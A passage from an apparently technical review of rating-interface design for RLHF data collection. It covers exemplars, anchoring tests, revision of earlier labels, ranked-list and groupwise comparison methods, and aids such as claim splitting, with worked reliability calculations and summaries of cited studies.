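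Economists call a similar pattern coherent arbitrariness. A person's valuations make sense relative to one another, but their overall level is partly arbitrary. In a study published in 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered more, but almost all the students offered more for the better of two related products, such as a fine wine and an ordinary one.

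A displayed number can influence ratings in the same way. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed people a recommender's prediction while they rated items. People tended to rate towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. An exemplar may influence ratings less, because it shows the score of a different item, while the prediction was for the item being rated. But people may trust their own earlier score more than a recommender's prediction.

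Showing raters their earlier scores can make each rater more consistent but make raters agree less with each other. Suppose raters A and B score the same five answers in two sessions, and by chance A starts out lenient and B strict. If they can't see their earlier scores, both gradually learn what typical answers look like, and their standards move closer together. If they can see them, both keep to the standard they started with.

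| | Without recall support | With recall support |
|---|---|---|
| A, session 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B, session 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| A, session 2 | 2, 3, 5, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B, session 2 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Intra-rater ICC, A | 0.86 | 1 |
| Intra-rater ICC, B | 0.85 | 1 |
| Inter-rater ICC, session 2 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

All the figures are absolute-agreement ICCs. Recall support makes each rater perfectly self-consistent, but by session 2 the two raters are two points apart on every answer. Without it, they would have matched exactly on three of the five answers. A developer who looked only at intra-rater consistency would choose the worse interface.

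The result depends on assuming that the raters would otherwise have converged. But agreement among the students who labelled Setswana tweets fell. If their standards drifted apart, exemplars from the first batch might have kept them together. Recall support therefore works best once raters share a standard, which a developer can establish with reference examples and then maintain with exemplars.

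An outdated exemplar can also slow a rater's learning, though this risk is smaller if raters can change its score when they no longer agree with it.

Exemplars may even inflate the measure of consistency itself. Suppose that true differences between answers have a variance of 1. Without recall support, error also has a variance of 1, so the retest ICC is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. With exemplars, error falls to 0.75, but 0.25 of this comes from mistakes in the exemplars' own scores. If the rater sees the same exemplars with the same answer at the retest, those mistakes recur, and the calculation treats them as real differences between answers:

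retest ICC with the same exemplars = (1 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.71

retest ICC with different exemplars = 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.57

The true gain is 0.07, but a retest with the same exemplars would make it look three times as large. Researchers should therefore change the exemplars between the two ratings and never show the repeated answer itself as an exemplar.

### Choosing exemplars for chatbot answers

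Exemplars should come from the same kind of task as the new answer. A rater scoring a medical explanation should see medical explanations they have already scored, because a poem with the same score would offer little to compare. Software can find similar prompts, but it should leave out nearly identical ones, or raters may copy their earlier score without reading the new answer closely. If the rater has scored nothing suitable, the interface should show no exemplar.

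Designers might be tempted to show the most recent answer at each score, as the early version of Stars+History did. Over a long project this could cause drift. Suppose that a rater matches each new 5 to the previous 5, with a typical error of 0.1 points. Each new answer then becomes the exemplar for the next one, and the errors build up. After n steps, the rater's standard for a 5 has typically moved by:

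0.1 × √n

After 100 steps the scores are off by a full point, even though each one looked right beside the one before it. If raters compare against the same exemplar every time, each score is only about 0.1 points off and the errors do not build up. But a fixed set of exemplars preserves any mistakes in its own scores, so the developer needs to check those first. The developer could have each rater score about 20 candidate exemplars twice, a few days apart and without seeing their earlier scores, and keep those with matching scores.

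Before scoring the candidates, raters should practise with a shared set of reference examples, so that their exemplars start from a common standard. The exemplars can then cover kinds of task that the developer's reference examples don't. Nobody has to write or agree on the exemplars, and raters may recognise them from having read them before.

Showing two exemplars at a time seems a sensible starting point, with one scored just below the likely score and one just above. Using more reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them. If each exemplar's score has an independent error of 0.5 points, averaging two reduces the error to about 0.35 and averaging four reduces it to 0.25. But each added exemplar helps less and gives the rater more to read, and List shows that a larger display does not guarantee better results. For each exemplar, the interface could show the prompt, the score and the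 rater's short note, and open the full answer on request.

The exemplars should appear after the rater has given a first score. Suppose the rater gives a new answer a 3. The interface shows two earlier answers, one that scored 2 and one that scored 4. If the new answer is clearly better than the 4, the rater can raise its score to 5, and the interface replaces the exemplars with a 4 and a 6. When the new answer fits between the two exemplars, the rater confirms the score.

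If raters give a first score before seeing the exemplars and can then revise it, the developer can record both scores and see how much the exemplars changed them. This order also keeps old scores from influencing the rater's first impression. But people may be reluctant to change a score they have already given, and raters who have seen the same exemplars many times will remember them when they give their first scores. Showing exemplars at the start would help raters sooner and save a step. Since neither order is clearly better, a pilot should test both.

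How the score is displayed may also matter. In laboratory experiments with recommender systems, showing a predicted rating as a graphic biased people less than showing it as a number, though no display removed the bias. An interface could mark each exemplar's position on the scale without the number.

### Testing for anchoring

To detect anchoring, a developer can vary which exemplars raters see beside the same new answer. A rater who uses them only for comparison should give the answer the same score beside an exemplar scored 2 as beside one scored 6. If the displayed scores pull the rater towards them, the answer will score higher beside the 6. Checking only whether exemplars change scores isn't enough, because correcting drift also changes scores.

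For this test, the exemplars should appear before the first score, and the software should assign each new answer to one of four conditions at random:

| Condition | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| No history | The new answer only |
| Unscored history | Earlier answers without their scores |
| Low exemplars | Earlier answers with low scores, and those scores |
| High exemplars | Earlier answers with high scores, and those scores |

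The strength of the pull is:

pull = (average new score beside high exemplars − average new score beside low exemplars) / (average score of high exemplars − average score of low exemplars)

Suppose the high exemplars average 6 and the low ones average 2, and new answers average 4.5 beside the high ones and 4.2 beside the low ones. The pull is then (4.5 − 4.2) / (6 − 2) = 0.075, so new scores move about 0.075 points for every point of difference in the exemplars. A pull of zero would suggest that raters are only comparing. A negative value would mean that a good exemplar makes the new answer look worse.

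The condition with unscored history helps show whether any pull comes from the visible scores or from the text of the answers. Santhanam and colleagues could not separate the two because they showed workers a standard reply together with its score of 100. If half of the unscored answers come from the low exemplars and half from the high ones, researchers can compare the two halves. A difference that appears only when the scores are visible must come from the numbers. If it appears without them, raters are responding to the text, or perhaps remembering the score they gave it.

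Detecting a small effect takes many ratings. With exemplars that average 2 and 6, a pull of 0.05 would shift scores by only 0.2 points. If scores in each condition have a standard deviation of one point, the test needs about 400 scores per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. It would need more if most of the scores came from a few raters. Each rater should work in all four conditions, so that a strict rater lowers the average in each equally.

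A second test can show whether recall support preserves the effect of the answers raters happen to score first. Half of the raters begin with a batch of weak answers and half with a batch of strong ones. Since people tend to use the whole scale, those who begin with weak answers will probably become more lenient. Everyone then scores the same mixed batch, some with exemplars from their first batch and some without. The two groups will probably differ at first, with or without exemplars. If the gap fades without exemplars but persists with them, the exemplars are preserving the effect of the first batch.

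In both tests, raters should score some answers again after about two weeks, with new exemplars for some of those answers and none for others. The repeat scores given without exemplars would show whether raters have learned a stable standard or depend on the display. If they depend on it, removing the display partway through a project could change the scores even if answer quality stays the same.

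## Does it help to let raters change earlier judgements?

Showing raters their earlier scores is less useful if some of those scores no longer reflect what they think. Many rating interfaces don't let raters change a score once they move on, even if later answers change their minds. Allowing revision can make labels more consistent. But a revised score may reflect other people's opinions rather than the rater's own, and a developer who stores only the final score cannot tell which.

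### How categories change as raters see more

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* to describe how people refine their idea of a category as they label. Someone who marks web pages as being about cats or not will eventually come across a page about lions or one that sells cat posters. Few people decide such cases before they start, and by the time they do, they have already labelled some of the pages that the decision affects.

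Suppose a rater judges 1,000 chatbot answers, and 100 of them, spread evenly through the batch, contain a warning that the user didn't ask for. The rater marks these answers acceptable at first, but after judging 400 answers decides that needless warnings make an answer unhelpful. If the rater can't change earlier judgements, about 40 of the 100 will be marked acceptable and 60 unacceptable. A reward model trained on these judgements will learn that such answers are acceptable 40% of the time, though the rater never believed this.

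Drift in strictness moves all scores in the same direction, so a developer who can measure it can subtract it. Concept evolution affects only certain kinds of item, so correcting every early score would introduce errors into the ones that were fine.

Amershi (2016) reports in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and repeated their own label 81.7% of the time on average. Random slips should turn about as many yeses into noes as noes into yeses. For six of the nine experts, significantly more changes went in one direction than the other, which suggests that their standard had moved. At the average rate, an expert would have changed about 37 labels. If there were only two labels to choose from, a split of 25 changes one way and 12 the other would be enough for significance. The test can't show when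 the standard moved, which may have been during the first session or in the weeks between.

### Grouping items while labelling

Kulesza and colleagues designed structured labelling to let people refine a category and update their earlier labels to match. Raters sort items into the main categories, such as "cat" and "not cat", but can also create named groups within each one. Pages about lions might go into a group called "lions" under "cat". If a rater later decides that only pet cats count, they can relabel all of those pages at once by moving the group to "not cat". Raters can also merge or split groups.

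The names help raters remember what they decided and why. In the example of the 100 warnings, a rater who had put those answers in a separate group could relabel them all in one step, without searching for the 40 early ones among 400.

An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items. A related patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, lists several ways to calculate the recommendation. One represents each page by its words, giving more weight to words that are frequent on that page but rare elsewhere. The software can then compare two pages, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

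similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the pages use the same weighted mix of words and 0 if they share none. This works well for finding pages on the same subject, but less well for grouping chatbot answers by quality, because a correct explanation and a wrong one may use almost the same words.

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, and found that people labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling. According to Amershi, people also revised their labels significantly more often with structured labelling and preferred it. The ordinary, manual and assisted versions differed significantly in consistency, number of revisions and number of groups. These results support the design as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the freedom to revise. Naming groups may have made people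 think harder about the category, and seeing the groups would have reminded them of earlier decisions.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing revision alone. It used CueFlik, a program that people teach to recognise a kind of image by giving it examples. Some users had a visual history and could undo actions, remove labels and return to earlier versions of the model. They used these functions and trained better models in the same time, although they performed more actions. One participant said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

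CueFlik's users could see at once whether a change had improved the model. People who rate chatbot answers usually get no such feedback, so they have less reason to change earlier ratings and less guidance when they do. The answers are also harder to group. One may be too long, cite a source that doesn't exist and still be the clearest of the batch, so it belongs in several groups. An interface could let raters attach several short tags to each answer, then find every answer with a given tag if they change their mind about that fault.

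### Leaving the decision until later

With structured labelling, each rater decides where a category's boundary lies. Developers often want to decide this themselves, but they can't write a rule for every awkward case before they have seen any. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) built *Revolt* for this situation. Crowdworkers label items without detailed guidelines, and the system uses their disagreements to find the ambiguous ones. The workers explain their labels for these items and sort the items into groups of related cases. The developer then gives each group a label.

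If several workers disagree about answers that refuse part of a request, the developer receives those answers as a group, along with the workers' reasons. The developer can accept them for one project and reject them for another without collecting new labels. The disagreement becomes a question about the guidelines, so nobody has to treat the minority's labels as careless work.

Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but cost more than ordinary crowd labelling. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how often the boundary changes. If Revolt cost one and a half times as much as a round of ordinary labels, it would save money once it spared the developer from labelling everything again. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one without collaboration.

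Revolt suits questions with a few possible labels. For scores from 1 to 7, a developer could still cap a group of answers at 4, but raters would have to judge the differences within the group. The possible labels can also change during a project. Park (2024) describes DynamicLabels, in which crowdworkers label items and suggest labels the developer hasn't thought of. In a study with 16 people, DynamicLabels made refining the set of labels more structured and flexible.

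### Slips, new standards and other people's answers

A changed score may correct a slip, apply a new standard to an old item or give way to someone else's answer. These changes look identical in a table of final scores, but they call for different treatment:

| Reason for the change | Likely sign | Score to use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater changes one item within seconds | Revised |
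| New standard | The rater changes several similar items together | Revised, once all similar items match |
| Another person's answer | The rater moves towards an answer just shown | Original, if the developer will average several raters |

Correcting slips is the safest use of revision. A rater who meant to press 6 but pressed 5 already knows the right score, and an undo button takes very little work to add. However, raters won't correct slips they don't notice.

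Changing earlier scores to fit a new standard is riskier, because the new standard may be no better than the old one. A rater who has just read ten excellent answers may want to lower all the earlier scores, and may regret it after reading ten poor ones. Raters could instead propose such a change, and the developer could review a few of the affected answers before accepting it. The proposals would also show whether several raters have run into the same gap in the guidelines.

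Letting raters change their answers after seeing someone else's can make individual answers more accurate. In 2016, Shah and Zhou proposed a method for crowdwork called self-correction. Workers first answer alone, then see a reference answer, which may be wrong, and can change their own. Workers who expect to see a reference answer have a reason to guess first and copy later, so the method depends on payment rules that reward honest effort at both steps.

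Copying the reference can make the raters' combined answer less accurate even when it makes each rater more accurate. Suppose that five raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, and the reference is correct 80% of the time. If they all copy the reference, each rater's accuracy rises to 80%, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 84% to 80%. The raters would also agree perfectly, so someone relying on the usual statistics would think their work had improved.

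People do move towards other people's scores. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores attributed to other reviewers who did not exist. They had no way of knowing this, and changing your mind when colleagues disagree can be sensible, but the scores contained no real second opinion. A randomised trial of discussions between reviewers at a machine learning conference, by contrast, found no evidence of herding, the tendency to follow the group.

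### Do people revise enough?

Even when raters have good reason to change a score, they may stay too close to the first one. Peer review offers a useful test because reviewers at many computer science conferences score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change their scores. Most scores change little or not at all. Liu and colleagues report that scores changed in only 9.8% of 12,154 reviews at the NeurIPS conference in 2016. At the CHI conference in 2020, authors replied to the reviews of 2,273 papers, and the average score moved by half a point or more for only 8% of them. Reviewers may have been anchored to their first scores, or the replies may not have convinced them.

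To separate the two, Liu and colleagues recruited 108 researchers to review an invented paper. The control group saw an animated chart in which the paper's method raised performance from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw a frozen frame showing performance of only 2.23. After this group scored the paper, Liu and colleagues told them that a technical error had frozen the chart, showed them the animation and invited them to revise their scores. They blamed a technical error because reviewers might otherwise have marked the authors down for a mistake. If people anchor on their first scores, the revised scores should remain below the control group's.

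The researchers compared the groups by the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen experimental one, with ties broken at random. A value of 0.50 means no difference.

| Score | First scores against control | Revised scores against control |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the paper's evaluation | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The frozen chart clearly lowered the scores for the paper's evaluation. The drop in overall scores was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). After revision, both gaps were gone, so there was no significant evidence of anchoring, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate amount. If the groups were about equal in size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.11, so half of the original gap in evaluation scores could have remained without showing up as significant in the trial.

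The result is somewhat reassuring for interfaces that ask for a first score before showing exemplars, because people seem able to revise a first score when they see a clear and objective reason to. But these reviewers had only one paper to reconsider, and the researchers told them exactly what had changed. A rater whose standard shifts over several days gets no such prompt and may have hundreds of earlier answers to reconsider. For that rater, not noticing which scores are out of date is probably a bigger obstacle than anchoring.

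### Placing each item in a ranked list

Raters have no old scores to revise if they rank items first and leave the scores until the end. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, LiRE, in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Raters judge short clips of simulated robots, and a halving search places each new clip in a ranked list, as in Nobarany and colleagues' Binary interface for films. Unlike in that interface, raters can also call two clips equal, which puts them in the same group. The software then turns the finished list into training pairs, treating each clip as better than every clip in a lower group and equal to the others in its own.

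Placing responses in a ranked list is meant to get more training data out of each judgement. If a rater places A below B and B below C, the list implies that C is better than A, although nobody compared them. It also suggests that the gap between C and A is larger than the gap between C and B. A reward model trained on all three pairs can learn something about the size of these differences, although the rater only chose "better", "worse" or "equal".

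Choi and colleagues measure the trade-off in two ways. Feedback efficiency is the number of training pairs divided by the number of comparisons. Sample diversity is the number of different clips divided by the number of comparisons. For a list of 100 clips without ties, the search needs at most 573 comparisons, which gives these figures:

| Method | Comparisons | Clips | Training pairs | Feedback efficiency | Sample diversity |
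|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 573 | 1,146 | 573 | 1 | 2 |
| One list of 100 | 573 | 100 | 4,950 | 8.6 | 0.17 |
| Five lists of 20 | 345 | 100 | 950 | 2.8 | 0.29 |

A single long list yields the most pairs, but the reward model is trained on far fewer clips. As a compromise, LiRE can build several short lists by limiting the number of comparisons for each. An earlier method, Sequential Preference Ranking (Hwang et al., 2023), compares each new clip with a previously collected one. It produces only short lists, and its feedback efficiency is about 1.4.

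LiRE outperformed existing methods on most of the simulated robot tasks. It differs from standard training in using a ranked list and also in replacing the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards themselves, which widens the differences between the best clips.

The extra pairs all depend on the same few judgements, so one mistake can make many of them wrong. If a new clip belongs at the top of a list of 100 but the rater wrongly places it below the middle one, the search continues in the lower half. The clip ends up about halfway down, and the mistake creates about 50 wrong pairs instead of the one it would have created if each pair were judged separately. Choi and colleagues report that LiRE holds up well when they add errors to the feedback, and they also tested it with real people. Even so, a rater who notices a misplaced item should be able to move it.

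Ranking cancels drift, as other comparisons do, but it doesn't solve concept evolution. Suppose that the rater ranks 50 answers mainly by detail, then comes to care more about brevity. The search relies on the list being in the right order, which it no longer is, so a new answer's place will depend on which old answers it is compared with. The rater would have to make new comparisons to re-rank some of the old answers. The method also relies on preferences never being circular, but those of Zhao and colleagues' painting experts occasionally were.

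### What revision does to the data

If the software overwrites old scores, the developer loses one way to measure how uncertain a score is. An answer that a rater changed from 3 to 6 is probably harder to judge than one that got a 6 straight away, but both are recorded as a 6. The developer also can't calculate how consistent the rater was before revising, or undo a change that turns out to be a mistake.

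Revising after seeing other people's scores also makes agreement statistics misleading. Suppose the true differences between answers have a variance of 1, and each of five raters makes independent errors with a variance of 1. The ICC is 0.50 for a single rater and 0.83 for the average of the five. Each rater then sees the group's average and moves halfway towards it. The average stays the same, so it is no more accurate. But the raters' distances from it have halved, which cuts the variance between them to a quarter. The single-rater ICC rises to 0.82, and the apparent reliability of the average rises to 0.96.

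If raters see one colleague's score instead of the average, revising can be worse than not revising. When four raters each move halfway towards the first rater's score, that rater's error makes up 60% of the error in the final average and each of the others contributes 10%. The variance of the average's error doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

Raters are also more likely to revise labels they can see. In the example of needless warnings, about 40 early answers need a new label. If the interface shows only the last 50 answers, the rater will see about five of these and leave the other 35 unchanged. The labels are then slightly more consistent overall but harder to repair, because the old and new standards overlap. Before the revision, the developer could have found the point where the standard changed and relabelled everything before it.

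Developers can create the same problem by asking raters to check only the scores that differ from their colleagues'. Raters will then correct some real errors, but they will rarely revisit errors that match the majority. Agreement will rise even if many of the changes are wrong. A fairer check would mix disputed answers with randomly chosen ones, without telling raters which are which. When a rater changes their standard, the interface should show them all the similar answers, wherever they came in the batch.

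### What to record

The simplest safeguard is for the software to save every version of a score, along with the time of each change and what was on the screen, such as exemplars, colleagues' answers or a suggested group. Without this information, a developer can't tell whether a rater reconsidered independently or responded to the display. A short menu of reasons, such as "wrong button" or "changed my mind about this kind of answer", would also help, but it can't replace the other records because raters may not always know why they changed a score.

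The developer should also keep a history of groups. The patent on structured labelling describes a database that stores raters' categories and tags, and how long they take to complete a tag and to assign an item. For AI training, the history should also record when a rater moves, merges or renames a group, and which version of the guidelines applied. A rater who moves 40 answers at once has made one decision, and counting it as 40 corrections would make them look far more erratic than they were.

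The record should include the scores that raters looked at again and left unchanged. Without these, a low rate of revision doesn't show whether raters stood by their scores or never looked at them again. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers took part in the discussion after the authors' replies for only 34% of reviews. If every changed score came from a reviewer who took part, 29% of the scores in those reviews changed, about three times the overall rate.

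## What do overviews, added information, training and machine suggestions change?

Reference examples and earlier scores give raters something to compare a new item with. Other aids change what raters notice in an item or how they choose between two items, and some give the rater a suggested answer to check. Few researchers who test these aids ask people to rate the same item twice, so most of the evidence concerns speed, errors and agreement between raters.

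### Comparing groups of items

In ordinary pairwise comparison, raters see two outputs and don't know what the rest are like. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that adds an overview. Software sorts video clips of a simulated robot by similarity and displays them in a circular chart, with single clips on the inside and increasingly large groups towards the edge. The rater picks two groups, removes any clip that doesn't belong, and marks which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Coloured lines help the rater remember which clips they have already compared and which ones won. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which several reward models disagree.

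Each judgement of two groups produces several training pairs. For groups of m and n clips, the software draws max(m, n) pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. For example, comparing five clips with three gives five pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried using all m × n pairs, but the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

A correct judgement about two groups can still produce wrong rankings for some pairs of clips. Suppose the clips in group A deserve scores of 4, 6 and 8, and those in group B deserve 3, 5 and 7. Group A is better on average, but in three of the nine possible pairs the clip from B is better. Raters can limit this problem by choosing groups that don't overlap in quality.

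Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both methods on a hopping robot, giving 21 minutes of feedback with each. They produced 86.7% more preferences when they compared groups than when they compared pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, against 12.8% for pairs. The researchers could count errors because they had told participants to reward movement to the right and, in a near-tie, height. At these rates, in the time a rater takes to give 100 preferences by comparing pairs, about 87 correct and 13 wrong, comparing groups would give about 167 correct and 20 wrong.

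The 86.7% counts training pairs, not separate judgements, so the extra pairs add less new information than the figure suggests. The drop in the error rate is small, and Kompatscher and colleagues report no significance test for it. Participants rated the group interface more efficient and useful but harder to use, and some found it more mentally demanding. Robots trained on their group judgements earned a higher average reward (1,043 against 648), but the researchers do not claim that this difference is significant with only ten participants.

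The paper also reports a 69% improvement in the robots' performance, but the raters were simulated and chose which groups to compare by using the true rewards, which real raters can't see. When the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.078). A version in which software chose the groups did worse than pairs. A preference from a group judgement therefore seems less useful than one from a direct comparison, unless the rater chooses the groups well.

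Groupwise comparison would be much slower for long text than for short clips. People can watch several clips at once, but they would need 16 minutes to read two groups of five 400-word answers at 250 words a minute. Kompatscher and colleagues also warn that their chart works best with fewer than 200 clips and may not suit the huge range of outputs from a language model.

### Pointing out details

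Raters may be inconsistent because they notice a detail one time and miss it another. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested a set of aids for people who compare videos of a robot arm moving cans. Buttons take the rater straight to important moments, such as collisions. Charts show how a clip differs most from the average, such as in the length of the arm's path. The software starts with varied pairs so raters see the range of behaviour early. About every ten pairs, it repeats an earlier one, then praises raters who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

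In the experiment, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface with two videos. Each person judged 105 pairs, ten of which appeared twice. People repeated their choice 89% of the time with FARPLS and 79% without it. If there were no ties and every pair were equally difficult, these figures would mean that raters chose against their usual favourite about 6% of the time with FARPLS and 12% without it.

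The gain came with 39% more labelling time (1,877 seconds against 1,350), or about five seconds more per pair. Participants found the work less boring with FARPLS and no more mentally demanding. Lyu and colleagues tested all the aids together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The messages alone may have made people more careful, or alerted them to the repeats. The repeats were also in the same session, when people could still remember some of their choices.

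The added information may also have changed what people were judging. In interviews before the experiment, participants said they would consider the arm's power use and contact force, which they couldn't see in the videos, if they had that information. Choices based on it may be better informed. But if a chart highlights the same unusual feature each time a pair appears, raters can become more consistent by following the chart, even if the feature matters little to them. The study had no outside standard for telling these possibilities apart.

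Highlighting did not raise agreement in a small study of text summaries. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained raters an interface in which clicking a word highlighted it throughout the article and its five summaries. The raters' average kappa was 0.59 with their old interface and 0.46 with the new one, and they worked more slowly with the new one. However, the researchers also changed the task from picking the best summary to ranking as many of the top summaries as the raters liked. The raters had six months' experience with the old interface and none with the new one, and the two sets of articles were different. Kappa was 0.52 for the last 100 judgements, so practice may have helped.

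All six raters said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it, while another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues point out that raters may feel pressure to praise a tool made by their employer. Records of what raters click are therefore better evidence than their opinions. In these records, how often raters changed their top choice was related to how well they agreed with each other, so a developer could use such changes to find difficult items.

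### Splitting answers into claims

Long answers are hard to compare because raters have to remember the first while they read the second. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested an interface that breaks each answer into short claims. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. A sentence about someone who wrote and directed two films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing.
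2. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler text.
3. Software links similar claims in the two answers and labels each link with a keyword.

Raters can still read the full answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that they can collapse the claims, sort them by relevance, or select a keyword to see every related claim in both answers.

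In an experiment with 160 people, each participant compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five without it. Their choices matched the preference labels in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Among the 138 people who were not always fully certain of their choices, DxHF raised agreement with the labels by 6.4 percentage points.

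Shi and colleagues call this match accuracy, but the existing labels are also human judgements and contain errors. Suppose that these labels identify the better answer 75% of the time and that their errors are independent of the participants' errors. A participant who is right with probability p would then match them with probability:

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p)

The observed match rates would correspond to accuracies of 83% with DxHF and 73% without it, so the true gain would be about twice the measured one. But if DxHF led people to share a bias with the original raters, the match rate would rise without any gain in accuracy. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the experiment does not measure intra-rater consistency.

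A smaller test with 36 people removed one feature at a time. The match was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without links and about 63% without the relevance shading. With only 108 judgements per version, chance could easily explain these differences.

Shi and colleagues say that DxHF, which shows answers as lists of claims, suits factual comparisons but not judgements of tone, style or coherence. An answer with accurate claims in a confusing order could look as good as a clear one. The relevance scores add another risk because they fade the same claims for every rater. If the model wrongly scores a safety warning as irrelevant, many raters may overlook it, and averaging their choices won't correct the mistake. Developers can check for this by comparing choices made with and without the fading on answers that contain a known fault.

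### Making instructions easier to find

Raters can also disagree because they don't see the instructions. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched people score AI answers in a survey for qualities such as correctness and fluency. Definitions of these qualities appeared only when the user hovered over a small icon, and clicking it sent them back to the top of the page. Most people struggled to find the definitions, and some found them only after the experimenter told them how. People also had to keep scrolling between the text and the questions.

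The researchers put the definitions in fold-out panels, added an introductory page, and kept the texts visible while raters scrolled. They gave every question the same labelled five-point scale. Five new raters then scored the same answers. The ICC was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for five raters using the old design, and the task took about 16 minutes longer. Much of the extra time went into written comments, which grew from an average of 52 words per person to 177.

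This is weak evidence that the new design improved agreement. The ICC was already close to its maximum, perhaps because the researchers included the best and worst outputs of four very different models. The published confidence interval is the same for both designs, −0.18 to 0.26, and contains neither ICC, so it can't be used to judge the difference. Raters chose the middle score less often with the new design (33 times, compared with 59), but the new scale labels could explain this.

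The study is more useful for finding faults than for measuring their effect. Even after the redesign, two of the five raters struggled to find the definitions. Watching a few people work before a project starts can reveal such problems with little effort, and fixing them then doesn't change the meaning of any scores.

### Teaching raters a rule

A learning algorithm has to assume something about how people choose. If raters follow a different rule, the reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from perfectly consistent choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring raters' choices closer to the assumed rule. They studied two main rules for comparing clips of a vehicle in a simple game. Partial return is the number of points the vehicle earns during the clip. Regret measures how far its decisions fall short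 of the best ones. In a game without chance:

regret = best total possible from the start − (points earned in the clip + best total possible from where it ends)

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and the goal adds 50. The vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A, it makes three moves towards the goal. In clip B, it makes three moves away but collects two coins.

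| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the clip | −3 | −1 |
| Best total possible from where it ends | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Clip B has the higher partial return, but clip A has the lower regret. With these numbers, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater who follows partial return will choose B 88% of the time and one who follows regret will choose A 98% of the time. If raters choose A because it shows better decisions, an algorithm that assumes they follow partial return will estimate that A earned more points, and may then treat coins as bad.

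Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants how the game was scored, so they knew which clip each rule favoured. Some participants then saw the regret or partial return of each clip on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these numbers, then judged clips from either the same game or a new one. For a third group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

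The researchers measured how well each rule predicted the choices, and how often the resulting reward model led to near-optimal play:

| Intervention | Intended rule | Choices closer to the rule? | Better reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
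| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the number worked for both rules, but a developer can't do this in practice, because calculating it requires the rewards they are trying to learn. Training is more practical, but it failed to move people towards regret in a new game. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble focusing and following the rule than those trained on partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them. Untrained people's choices were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

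Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, regret differs from a third rule, the change in expected return, which includes good and bad luck. Neither new question moved choices significantly towards its intended rule, and the one meant for the third rule, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them significantly towards regret instead. Developers should therefore pilot a new question before assuming that raters interpret it as intended.

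These experiments were small, with 9 or 10 people per group, or about 40 when the number was on screen. The researchers judged the reward models from graphs of performance, without significance tests. Nobody judged a clip twice, so the experiments did not test whether following the intended rule more closely improves intra-rater consistency, though a clear rule plausibly could.

For chatbots, the choice of rule matters mainly when raters judge long conversations or tasks with many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most current comparisons involve single answers, for which the rules make little difference.

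### Does training change the preference?

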